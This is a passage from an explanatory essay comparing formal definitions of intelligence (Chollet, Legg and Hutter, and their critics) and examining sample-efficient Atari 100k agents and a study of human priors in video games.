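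The values also depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes *H* by at most a constant, since a program can include a translator. Gurevich points out that this constant, which theorists usually treat as harmless, matters in a ratio. If the missing part of a solution is 1 bit and the whole is 100, the generalization difficulty is 1/100. In a language where every length is a million bits greater, it becomes 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1, so the same task goes from nearly the easiest possible to nearly the hardest.

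This objection matters more for some uses of the definition than for others. Suppose that a change of language adds 1,000 bits to every length in the worked example. *GD* rises to 1,300 / 2,000, or 0.65. *P* and *E* are built from differences, in which the extra bits cancel, so only their denominator changes. *P* falls to 0.1, and *E* falls to 0.25 for the fast learner and 0.65 for the slow one. The ratios are now about 1.86 and 0.87 instead of 0.43 and 0.20, but the fast learner is still a little over twice as efficient as the slow one. A comparison of two learners on one task can therefore remain valid after a uniform change of this kind, but an absolute score cannot. An average over several tasks cannot either, because the extra bits inflate the scores most where solutions are short. Gurevich accepts that fixing a language with little built-in knowledge can reduce the problem, but he concludes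 that algorithmic information theory is an inspiration for Chollet's approach and not its foundation.

Even with exact values of *H*, the result would depend on the scope and on the weights *ω*. Suppose that the learner with 0.43 in the worked example gets only 0.10 in another game, where the slower learner gets 0.40. If skill in the two games is equally valuable, the averages are about 0.27 and 0.30, so the slower learner of the first game has the higher average. If skill in the first game is worth twice as much, the averages become 0.48 and 0.40, and the other learner's is higher. The mathematics does not determine which weights are right. Chollet accepts this, and holds that a system's intelligence can be described only relative to a scope. For comparisons with people, he recommends tasks that people can do and systems that start with priors similar to theirs.

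*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that efficiency varies a lot between stages of learning and between subjects. One learner may reach a moderate level first but take longest to reach a high one, so the ranking can also depend on the required skill level *θ* that the tester sets. As an example of variation between subjects, Agent57 needed far more practice for Skiing than for most other Atari games.

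Chollet offers his definition as a useful guide for research and test design, not as the one true definition of intelligence, and other researchers have proposed quite different ones. Test designers would have to replace *H* with something they can compute. Chollet published his first set of puzzles with the definition but gave no figure for the set's generalization difficulty.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now uses simpler substitutes for the quantities in his formal definition. To check that two of its games are sufficiently different, its developers ask whether one program that solves both could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games probably have too much in common. This is a rough form of relative complexity that uses programs people can write. Instead of measuring a learner's experience in bits, the foundation counts the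 actions a player takes to finish a level on first encounter and compares that count with a human baseline. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates this action efficiency with learning efficiency and expresses the hope that it will allow the first formal comparison between people and AI.

Actions are easy to count, and the method is the same for a person and a machine. Like *H*, an action count excludes computation, since a system may reason for any length of time between moves. Unlike *P* and *E*, it cannot distinguish a player who learned the game quickly from one who already knew something useful about it.

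## Whether efficiency is the right thing to measure

The ARC Prize Foundation counts actions because it thinks practice is the resource that matters in learning. Other researchers would count a different resource, or none at all. Some also object to using people as the standard for machines, which Chollet considers necessary.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a formal definition of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), twelve years before Chollet's. They reviewed what psychologists and AI researchers had said about intelligence and condensed it into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

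An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that returns an observation and a numerical reward after each action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one. If they are biased, an agent that detects the bias can get more reward by changing its guess.

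The agent's universal intelligence is

*Υ* = Σ 2⁻ᴷ · *V*

The sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment. *K* is the environment's algorithmic complexity in bits, which Chollet writes as *H*. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

Legg and Hutter chose these weights because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. People continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated rule fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. If simple environments carry more weight, an agent that prefers simple explanations earns more reward on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to simplicity as a reason for Legg and Hutter's formula.

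Deep Blue does very badly on this measure. Suppose that chess takes 500 bits to describe and a simple guessing game takes 10. Perfect results at chess would then add about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹ to an agent's score, whereas earning 0.01 more in the guessing game would add about 0.00001. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a basic learner that records which rewards followed each action and usually repeats the best one. So even someone who measures intelligence purely by achievement can conclude that winning at chess shows almost none of it, if they measure achievement across enough tasks.

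The formula has no term for practice, so an agent could train for thousands of years before the test without lowering its score. Slow learning during the test does lower the score, because the agent earns less while it learns. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with two agents, before they introduce the limit on total reward. One earns 0.9 per round from the start. The other explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds their totals are 90 and 36, and the explorer doesn't catch up until round 640. If it had explored before the test, it would have been ahead from the first round. Chollet would count whatever it learned beforehand as prior knowledge, which lowers an agent's score under his definition.

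Chollet objects to the claim of universality. He argues that one can measure intelligence only over a chosen range of tasks, and that even people are specialists. For instance, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest known rules of thumb at finding the longest. They solve spatial puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. He compares this to physical fitness, because a fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, but the human body is useless in almost every part of the universe.

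He also cites the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats any other on average when all possible problems have equal weight. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues use the same theorem in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) to argue against any definition that covers everything computable. Legg and Hutter had already answered this objection in 2007. Their definition gives problems unequal weights, so the theorem doesn't apply. Chollet himself says that the problems that matter in our universe don't have equal weights either.

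Goldfeder and colleagues add that if a system with finite energy spread it over infinitely many tasks, it would have almost none for each. This may limit how high any real system can score, but a scale can be useful even if no system reaches the top.

The objection is more convincing when applied to the choice of weights. Weighting by simplicity is also a decision about which tasks matter, and it favors tiny environments that few people have reason to care about. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialized for handling information from the senses. They would consider such a result a discovery about people. Chollet could reply that it would show a fault in the measure, because AI researchers set out to build something like human intelligence.

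Gurevich's point about programming languages applies here too. An agent that excels in an environment with a 10-bit description gets four times as much credit as one that excels equally in an environment with a 12-bit description. In another language the two lengths could be reversed, and so could the agents' ranking. Legg and Hutter admit this can happen, but they expect it to matter little for highly intelligent agents as long as the language is simple.

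### Judging by results alone

Legg and Hutter hold that an agent is intelligent if it performs well in a wide enough range of environments. They apply this even to Block's machine with its enormous table of stored replies. They "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, because either way it can solve a huge range of problems.

They defend the view with an imaginary rat that learns and solves problems as well as a person. We would not call the rat more intelligent than a person just because its brain is far smaller. They conclude that we do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses. They also consider a new kind of computer, far more powerful than any we have. It would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they used so much computation.

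Both examples are about the resources needed for thinking, and neither shows that practice is irrelevant. If one pupil needs ten lessons to learn what another learns in one, teachers take that as a sign of a difference in intelligence. Legg and Hutter similarly write that intelligence seems to be the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows. They attribute dealing with a difficult problem immediately to experience, and point out that a system could eventually solve a problem by trying a vast number of solutions, which might take little intelligence. Their informal view is therefore closer to Chollet's than their formula is.

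Nobody can test an agent in every environment, and developers can prepare a program for a finite test, much as Evans wrote ANALOGY for one kind of puzzle. Legg and Hutter suggest generating test environments at random. They warn that testers who instead use a fixed order must reset the agent between environments so that it can't cheat by learning the order.

This precaution resembles Chollet's demand for new tasks, and someone who cares only about results needs it as well.

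The two views still differ when two systems do equally well on new tasks. Suppose each solves 80 out of 100 unfamiliar puzzles, but one had trained on millions of related puzzles and the other on a few hundred. Judged by results, they are equally intelligent, but Chollet would rate the system with less training higher. A defender of the results view can reasonably ask why this should matter to anyone using the systems. One reason is that the system with more training may do worse on puzzles less like those it trained on, which researchers can test.

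### Samples, computation, energy and time

People who agree that efficiency matters may still disagree about which resource to measure. Suppose that two programs learn a new board game to the same standard. The first plays 200 games and analyses each one for half an hour on a single processor that draws 100 watts. The second plays 20,000 games and uses six seconds of processor time on each, with the work divided among 100 processors that draw 500 watts each.

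| Learner | Games | Processor time | Elapsed time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 200 | 100 hours | 100 hours | 10 kWh |
| Quick | 20,000 | 33 hours | 20 minutes | 17 kWh |

The careful learner is a hundred times as efficient in games played and somewhat more efficient in energy. The quick learner uses a third of the processor time and finishes 300 times as fast. Some of these rankings could change even if the learning methods stayed the same. For example, if the quick learner ran on 100-watt processors, it would use about 3 kWh, which is less than the careful learner uses.

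Chollet chooses information, which is closest to the number of games in this example. His stated reason is that he thought in 2019 that information efficiency was the most useful thing for AI researchers to work on. He also observes that it is often a proxy for energy and risk. An animal that learns to hunt in fewer attempts uses less energy and has fewer chances to get hurt.

The proxy works less well for board games on a computer, where practice games take few resources and losing one harms nobody. The careful learner's need for fewer games would matter a great deal if each game required a human opponent. With a simulator, the quick learner's owner might reasonably prefer to save processor time. Chollet's choice is therefore most useful for tasks where experience is scarce. These include most tasks that are new to the developers, since nobody has had time to build a simulator for them.

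Legg and Hutter would leave computation out of the definition of intelligence, but they describe finding algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computation as a key goal of AI. We can accept this goal without settling which resource belongs in the definition by reporting the level of skill together with the amount of each resource used to reach it. The table does this for the two learners, with a separate column for each resource.

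Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, also propose to measure learning, by how fast a system acquires new skills. They don't specify whether "fast" means with few examples, with little computation or in a short time, so their measure could favor either learner.

Supporters of measuring learning rather than performance argue that performance would have to be tested on an endlessly growing list of tasks, whereas speed of adaptation is a single clear quantity. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because speed of adaptation also varies by task, so the tester still has to choose the tasks.

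### People as the standard

Chollet compares machines with people because he thinks researchers can currently make meaningful assessments only within the range of tasks that matter to people. He does not think that human intelligence is the only kind or the highest possible.

Goldfeder and colleagues say their proposal is closest to his, but they reject both the human benchmark and the word "general". They argue that people seem general only because we overlook what we cannot do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player in history. They say he is good at chess only by human standards, because ordinary computers play far better. In place of artificial general intelligence, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outdo people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot.

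The Carlsen example is about skill, but they want to measure adaptation. Carlsen reached his level after playing a tiny fraction of the games AlphaZero played. The example does show that people may have a lower ceiling than machines, which a measure of learning speed alone would miss. Their definition also still relies on human performance, which a system has to exceed. They don't say what makes a task outside the human range "useful", so their definition has the same gap as Chollet's formula, in which someone has to choose the weights.

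Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) raise a more fundamental objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they argue that this capacity can't be reduced to a single number without arbitrary choices. Someone would have to sort all tasks into types, weight each type, measure performance on each and combine the results. One scheme might give a system a score of 3.56, but an equally plausible scheme would give it a very different score.

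They find the human standard arbitrary for similar reasons. People learn language easily, but they have a small working memory, do arithmetic slowly and forget facts quickly. Anyone who builds a test around human strengths treats these weaknesses as unimportant. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, but nobody uses them as the standard.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours, in its behavior or in the way it works. They expect AI to be "strange", meaning superhuman at some things, worse than people at others, and prone to errors few people would make, even in areas where it excels. In one of their examples, someone alters a picture too slightly for people to notice, and an image-recognition program that normally recognises such pictures mislabels it. Critics have taken this as proof that the programs never learned the concepts.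 Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs respond consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. People are also subject to optical illusions, which we don't treat as evidence that they lack general intelligence.

They infer that one bizarre failure does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that success on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, does not show that a system has it. This seems right for single results, and would apply to a championship match as well as a few defeats. It is a weaker defence of a system that fails in many different ways, because repeated failures narrow the range of goals the system can achieve.

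Their argument against a single scale is strongest when each system is better than the others at some task. If one learner is better than another at every task, it ranks higher under any set of positive weights. But in the last section's example, each of the two learners was more efficient in one game, so the ranking depended on the weights. Chollet already accepts that such choices are subjective, so his view is closer to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's than it first appears. He can reply that a ranking is still useful when the choices are public. The decathlon's points table is also somewhat arbitrary, but athletes and spectators can use it to agree on who won.

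A single number also loses little information if the things it combines are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that abilities may be correlated for the puzzles in IQ tests, but they doubt that this extends to the whole range of human abilities, and they see even less reason to expect it in machines.

José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which Legg and Hutter describe, is an attempt to build a common scale without using human performance as the standard. It consists of letter sequences with gaps to fill. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between a series that moves forward through the alphabet and one that moves backward. The complexity measure includes running time as well as program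 length, which makes it computable. People have taken the test, and their results seem reasonable. The test provides an objective ranking of difficulty for one kind of puzzle, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel's question about how to weigh that kind against others remains. Legg and Hutter criticize the test because the test-taker never has to act on an environment and learn from the consequences, as a game player does.

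### Disagreements about words and about facts

Some of these disputes would remain even if everyone had all the evidence. Goldfeder and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, rejected their claim that people are not general. He holds that the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. They reply that nobody has enough of these to learn more than a tiny fraction of possible tasks. The two sides disagree mainly about what "general" should mean, and no experiment on real people would decide between them, because Hassabis's claim is about unlimited resources and theirs is about limited ones.

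Much of the dispute over efficiency is about how to define intelligence. Legg and Hutter treat computational efficiency as separate from intelligence, while Chollet builds information efficiency into the definition. Both sides could agree on every figure for a system's scores, practice and computation and still disagree about which to call intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would add that any way of weighing accumulated skill against the ability to learn is arbitrary. On that view, there is no fact about whether AlphaZero or a bright beginner is more intelligent overall, though there are facts about what each can do and how fast each learns.

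Other disagreements do lead to different predictions. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a specialist to beat a generalist that has the same resources. Researchers could test this by training one network on chess alone and another on chess, shogi and Go, with the same total computation, and having them play chess against each other. Either network could win, because learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge.

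One could also rank many systems by how efficiently they learn one group of games, then again on an unrelated group. A single figure for learning efficiency would be informative if the two rankings were nearly the same. If they were barely correlated, Chilson and Schwitzgebel would be right that an average hides most of what one wants to know.

Researchers could test whether efficiency matters beyond the score itself by taking systems that do equally well on familiar tasks but needed very different amounts of practice, and giving them all the same unfamiliar tasks with the same small amount of practice. Chollet's view implies that the systems that needed less practice on the familiar tasks should usually do better on the new ones. If they did no better, knowing how much they had practiced earlier would not improve predictions of their performance on the new tasks based on their earlier scores.

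## Experience: learning Atari games in two hours of play

Atari games make it easy to compare how much practice learners need, because researchers can stop every learner after the same number of frames. For years, leading agents trained on more and more frames. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) describes an increase from 10 billion training frames to 100 billion, which is 52.7 years of continuous play, and points out that no person could have set an Atari record with that much practice, since the games were not yet that old.

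*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) set a strict limit on how much an agent can play. It first appeared some months before Chollet's paper and started from the same complaint, that people learn these games in minutes while the best agents needed the equivalent of weeks. Its test, which researchers now call Atari 100k, gives an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. At each step the agent picks an action and the game repeats it for four frames, so the agent plays each game for 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes at 60 frames a second.

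The limit also makes the comparison with people fairer. The human reference scores come from a professional tester who had about two hours of practice before the evaluation, as Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues note in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023). Researchers have reused these scores ever since. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) calls them "fixed game-specific references" and takes them from the original DQN work, while other papers credit a 2016 publication. "Human level" in this test therefore means an old average from a professional tester after about two hours of practice, not the level of a typical player or an expert.

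### What the averages hide

Points in different games are not comparable, so researchers convert them to a human-normalized score:

score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random play gets 0 and the human reference gets 1, or 100%. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, give the numbers for Alien, a maze game. Random play earns 184.8 points and the human reference is 7,128.0. BBF, the agent that Schwarzer and colleagues introduced, averaged 1,092.4 after its two hours. Its score is

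(1,092.4 − 184.8) / (7,128.0 − 184.8) = 907.6 / 6,943.2 ≈ 0.13

or about 13% of the human level.

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the same agent averaged 341.6 points. The human reference is 30.0 and random play gets 0.9, so the agent's score is 1,171%. Its mean score across the two games is 592%, although it is far worse than the tester at one of them.

The per-game results of Feigenbaum and colleagues give BBF a mean human-normalized score of 197% across all 26 games, but it beats the human reference in only nine. Breakout, Demon Attack, Boxing and Krull account for about 61% of the total, and the other 22 games average 90%. Normalized scores become very large where the human tester did only slightly better than random play. In Boxing, the tester scored 12.0 points and random play 0.3, so each extra point adds more than 8 percentage points.

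The median, the middle score when the games are ranked by score, is 73%. Higher scores on the best games would not change it. Many researchers now prefer the interquartile mean (IQM), which is the average of the middle half of the scores from all runs of all games. For this version of BBF, the IQM is 84%.

An agent can have an IQM of 100% and still fail completely in some games, because the IQM excludes the worst quarter of runs. In Private Eye, BBF averaged 33 points, compared with a human reference score of 69,571. Schwarzer and colleagues therefore also report an "optimality gap", the average shortfall from the human level with no credit for exceeding it. BBF's gap was 0.34 in its strongest setting. They observed in 2023 that no agent had reached the human level in all 26 games without far more than two hours of data.

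### How agents came to need less practice

SimPLe, an agent built by Kaiser and colleagues, learned a simulator of each game. It played 6,400 steps of the real game and trained a network to predict the next frame and reward from the last four frames and the chosen action. It then practised in the simulator before returning to the real game for another 6,400 steps. After 15 rounds it had taken 102,400 real steps, including some at the start, and 15.2 million simulated ones. Small errors grow when a network keeps predicting from its own predictions, so each simulated stretch usually lasted 50 steps and started from a recorded moment of real play.

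SimPLe learned faster than the agents it was compared with, but its median score was 14% of the human level. Other researchers then adjusted Rainbow, a descendant of DQN without a simulator, to suit the small budget of play. Each agent did better in 13 of the 26 games, so the simulator might not have been the reason for SimPLe's advantage.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to pass the human average within the two-hour limit. It builds on MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns how a game works without being given the rules. Like AlphaZero, EfficientZero searches through possible continuations before it acts. It compresses the screen into a list of numbers and predicts how an action will change them, rather than predicting whole pictures.

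MuZero did poorly with so little data, so Ye and colleagues made three changes to it to create EfficientZero. MuZero's model of the game learned only from rewards, estimated values and moves, which carry little information per step. One change was to also compare the list of numbers the model predicts for the next screen with the list computed from the actual screen, which corrects hundreds of numbers at each step.

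The second change is that EfficientZero predicts the total reward over several steps, so it does not have to predict the exact frame on which a reward arrives. When a player in Pong fails to move toward the ball, it is easy to see that the point will soon be lost, but hard to tell on which frame.

The third change is that EfficientZero relies less on rewards recorded early in training and uses its current model to estimate the rest of the score. Those rewards show what the agent scored as a beginner, which may be much less than it would score from the same situation after improving. With these changes, EfficientZero beat the human reference in 14 of the 26 games. DQN performed about as well on average, but used 500 times as much data.

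BBF gets comparable results without a simulator or search. It uses a much larger network than DQN and learns more from every step. Both agents store their past steps and update their weights using batches of them. DQN makes one update for every four new steps, while BBF makes eight for every new step, or 32 times as many. BBF therefore makes 800,000 updates in two hours of play.

This fails with an ordinary agent, because the network fits its earliest experience too closely and becomes worse at learning from later experience. Schwarzer and colleagues found that enlarging the network of BBF's predecessor made its performance collapse. After every 40,000 updates, BBF resets the last layers of its network to random values and moves the earlier layers halfway toward random values, but it keeps the stored experience and learns from it again. After each reset, it first estimates values from the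 rewards of the next ten steps, which is fast but imprecise, and gradually shortens this to three. It also learns to predict its own later internal representations, much as EfficientZero does. Removing that objective lowered its scores substantially.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) returned to search and the problem of old experience in *EfficientZero V2*. Their agent goes back to a stored situation, runs a new search from it with the current model and averages the values it finds. It also searches over a sample of possible actions, which lets it control simulated robots, whose joints can move by any amount. It did better than DreamerV3, a widely used agent that trains in a learned simulator, on 50 of 66 tasks from Atari and robot control. This breadth matters more for the efficiency reading than a few extra points in Breakout, because one learning method had to handle quite different kinds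 of task.

Several groups have since improved existing agents. *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces EASimulus, a version of the 2025 agent Simulus whose simulator also predicts which parts of the screen are about to change. Feigenbaum and colleagues trained five BBF networks together and averaged their estimates, which reduces the effect of any one network's errors.

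Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, also use several networks, and they prevent a loop that makes the estimates too high. When an action earns a reward, the network raises its estimate for that action on similar screens too. It then uses the raised estimate to calculate the value of what follows the same action, which raises the estimate again. Preventing this loop clearly helped in Alien, where rewards are frequent, but made little difference in three other games.

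| Agent | Year | Mean | Median | IQM | Games above human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 195% | 112% | 102% | 14 |
| BBF | 2023 | 225% | 92% | 105% | 12 |
| Simulus | 2025 | 161% | 74% | 91% | 12 |
| EASimulus | 2026 | 182% | 77% | 100% | 12 |
| Five BBF networks | 2026 | 200% | 76% | 96% | 10 |
| Chen and colleagues | 2026 | 180% | 105% | 107% | 14 |

The first two rows use figures from Schwarzer and colleagues, and Peng and colleagues ran both versions of Simulus themselves. The mean, median and number of games for the five networks are calculated from their per-game scores. These networks were updated only twice per step to save computation, and a single BBF network had an IQM of 84% under the same conditions.

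Claims of a record here should be treated with caution. Peng and colleagues leave search-based agents out of their comparison. Chen and colleagues leave out EfficientZero, which in 2021, five years earlier, had a higher median than their agent and beat the human reference in the same number of games.

Progress has been slow in some games. In Alien, a tuned Rainbow scored 802, EfficientZero 809, and BBF 1,173 at its strongest setting. In 2026 the agent in *NASDAQ* (2026) scored 1,183 and the five BBF networks 1,205, which is still only 15% of the human level. Similar agents with far more practice have passed the human level in Alien, but they cannot yet learn the game well in two hours, as the human tester could.

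### Computation in place of experience

BBF makes eight updates per step, using computation in place of some of the experience that DQN needed. Schwarzer and colleagues found that BBF kept improving as they raised the number of updates. BBF learned a game in about ten hours on half of one data-centre graphics processor. EfficientZero took about eight and a half hours, but on four graphics processors and about 512 processor cores. Feigenbaum and colleagues raised the IQM from 84% to 96% by using five networks instead of one, which took about eight times as much processor time.

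BBF also needs far fewer updates than DQN, though each one takes more computation because its network is larger. DQN took 50 million steps in its 200 million frames and made one update for every four steps, or 12.5 million in total. BBF makes 800,000.

Computation can replace play only up to a point. Chen and colleagues tried one, two, four and eight updates per step in four games. Their agent did best with a moderate number of updates in Alien and Amidar and with few in Breakout, while in Bank Heist it kept improving with more. They suggest that when updates are too frequent, a few weights grow disproportionately large and the network fits its recent data too closely before the next reset. SimPLe likewise did poorly with 20,000 real steps, even though it could practise in its simulator.

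Chollet's version of the efficiency reading allows all this because his formula doesn't count computation. Studying a stored step again adds nothing to experience, since the learner already has it. The slow learner in the worked example could have matched the fast one by recording what it saw the first time and reviewing it by itself. SimPLe's 15.2 million simulated steps don't count as added experience either, because the simulator was built from the real steps.

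So someone who holds Chollet's view cannot dismiss these results by saying that they took a lot of computing power. That objection applies if one measures efficiency in energy or elapsed time. BBF needs ten hours to learn from less than two hours of play, whereas a person learns during the game.

In about half of these 26 games, agents no longer need hundreds or thousands of times as much experience as people. The huge amounts of practice behind DQN and Agent57 had made that need seem unavoidable, so the results also remove one argument against game-trained agents.

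### Which games, and tuned by whom

The 26 games are not a fair sample of Atari. Kaiser and colleagues selected games that existing methods could solve, and for the final set they required that either SimPLe or Rainbow do better than random play within 100,000 steps. These criteria exclude games where an agent may play for hours before it finds any reward. Feigenbaum and colleagues say the remaining games do not require advanced exploration or memory.

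Schwarzer and colleagues also ran BBF on 29 Atari games outside the 26-game set and found them considerably harder. On the efficiency reading, intelligence is measured only over a stated range of tasks, so researchers can test on a limited selection of games. But they can't generalize from these 26 games to Atari as a whole, still less to new games in general.

Tuning is a more serious problem, because researchers have worked with the same games since 2019 and keep the settings that raise the scores. Each choice of setting puts a little information about the games into the agent before it starts, and on Chollet's account this information belongs to the priors. The limit of 100,000 steps applies only to a single run, not to the earlier runs in which the developers compared settings.

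Some evidence suggests that the tuning did not matter much for BBF. Its main features helped at least as much on the 29 other games as on the 26, and on both sets it roughly matched a DQN agent that had 500 times as much data. A setting such as the number of updates per step also contains very little information compared with a strategy for Alien. But the 29 games run on the same console as the 26, and researchers had also used them for years to develop the methods that went into BBF.

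Developers also supply other knowledge. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) describes the usual preparation. The software turns the frames grey, shrinks them to 84 by 84 pixels, and gives the agent the last four together so that it can see movement. It also reduces every reward to −1, 0 or +1, so the agent doesn't have to handle single points in one game and thousands in another. These steps build in prior knowledge, but not about what a ghost or a ladder does.

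BBF must be responding to what is on the screen rather than replaying a memorised sequence of moves. The standard version of the test leaves memorisation possible because it adds no randomness to the controls, so Schwarzer and colleagues also trained BBF with "sticky actions", where a quarter of the time the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new choice. A fixed sequence of moves would soon go wrong under these conditions, but BBF's scores hardly changed.

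Atari 100k tests an agent on the game it has just practised, and Chen and colleagues note that training and evaluation use identical layouts. Under Chollet's formula this is the test's most damaging feature, since a learner gets no credit where the evaluation only repeats the practice. Learning a game in two hours instead of 38 days is still clearly an important improvement, so giving the learning methods no credit would be too harsh. But the improvement is in sample efficiency at fixed games, and the test does not measure what happens when the game changes.

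Tests with more variety usually allow much more practice. Chen and colleagues also trained their agent on Procgen, a set of games with program-generated levels, and evaluated it on levels it had not seen. After 25 million steps, 250 times the Atari limit, the agent reached a mean score of 0.40, normalized between a minimum and a maximum, compared with 0.33 for an older method. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) reports the first agent to outperform human experts at Crafter, a survival game that demands memory and attention to small details, within 10 million steps, or 100 times the Atari limit. These budgets are conventions, so the agents may not have needed every step, but nobody has shown results like those in Atari 100k on such tests with two hours of play.

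The agents also learn each game separately. BBF begins Alien with random weights even if another copy has just mastered Ms. Pac-Man, which also involves running through a maze and eating dots while being chased by monsters. A person who had played one would start the other with an advantage. Learning from nothing is compatible with the efficiency reading, but an agent that does so cannot use its first twenty-five games to learn the twenty-sixth faster.

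Starting from nothing also counts in the machine's favour when it is compared with the tester. Both had about two hours of experience with the game, but the tester had also spent a lifetime seeing objects fall, bounce and collide, and had presumably played other video games. If an agent with almost no priors reaches the same score after the same amount of practice, its *P* + *E* is smaller, so by Chollet's measure it may have learned that game more efficiently. That depends on how much of the tester's skill came from the two hours of play and how much from earlier experience.

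## Priors: what people bring to a new video game

People may learn a new video game quickly because they are good at learning, or because they already know most of what it requires. When a game stops matching what they know, they should slow down a great deal if knowledge is the main reason, but only a little if learning ability is.

### A platform game with its clues removed

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) changed how a game looks but kept its structure. In their game, a small figure climbs ladders between platforms, avoids spikes and an angry pink enemy, picks up a key and takes it to a door. There is no score along the way. The researchers told players to finish as fast as possible using the arrow keys, but said nothing about the goal. They recruited 120 new players for each version.

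One version showed every object as a block of plain colour, which hid its meaning. Another reversed the meanings, so that the enemy and the spikes looked like coins and ice cream, and the ladders looked like fire. The researchers also hid which things were objects by covering every space on the platforms with a coloured block, most of which did nothing.

They also hid affordances (the actions an object allows, such as standing on a platform or climbing a ladder) by filling the empty space with textures that resembled platforms and ladders. A further version also gave every platform and ladder a different look, so a player who had found one ladder could not use its appearance to recognise the next. Other versions changed how the game worked. In one, climbing ladders required alternating left and right presses. In others, things fell sideways instead of down, or the arrow keys were reversed.

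| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Meanings hidden | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Meanings reversed | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Meanings and objects hidden | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Affordances hidden | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Affordances hidden, like things look unlike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Ladders work differently | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
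| Sideways gravity | about 3 | more than original | more than original |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | more than original | more than original |
| All visual clues hidden | 20 | 40 | about 9 times original |

Dubey and colleagues rank the priors about objects by how much removing each one hurts players' performance. The most important is the idea that distinct objects are worth exploring, followed by the idea that things that look alike behave alike. Meanings and affordances come next and matter about equally, and knowledge of how to handle particular objects comes last. They note that infants seem to acquire these priors in roughly the same order. Babies have a primitive notion of objects at two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but they don't recognise individual objects quickly and accurately until 18 to 24 months.

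The top of this ranking needs care because the versions overlap. Hiding the objects also hid their meanings, which alone added 2.5 minutes, so the loss of objects accounts for a further 3.4 minutes. Hiding affordances added 2.9 minutes, and by the same subtraction, making things of the same kind look different added another 2.9. Objects stay first, but similarity and affordances tie. The version with hidden objects may also exaggerate their importance, because it gave players dozens of false leads. Players took longer when meanings were reversed than when they were hidden, which shows that false leads do extra harm.

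The altered screens might have been harder to see. To check this, Dubey and colleagues ran a learning agent on similar versions of a smaller game, because the full game was too hard for it. They gave the agent a bonus for curiosity because standard methods made no progress without one. The agent took about as long without meanings, objects or affordances as with them, so visual complexity is probably not what slowed people down. It needed nearly twice as many moves when things of the same kind looked different. Its network applies the same pattern detectors across the whole screen, so its designers had built in an assumption of similarity, although the agent supposedly started from nothing.

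Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, a robot stands near a princess, and rewards are hidden in the empty space. All 30 people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Frostbite

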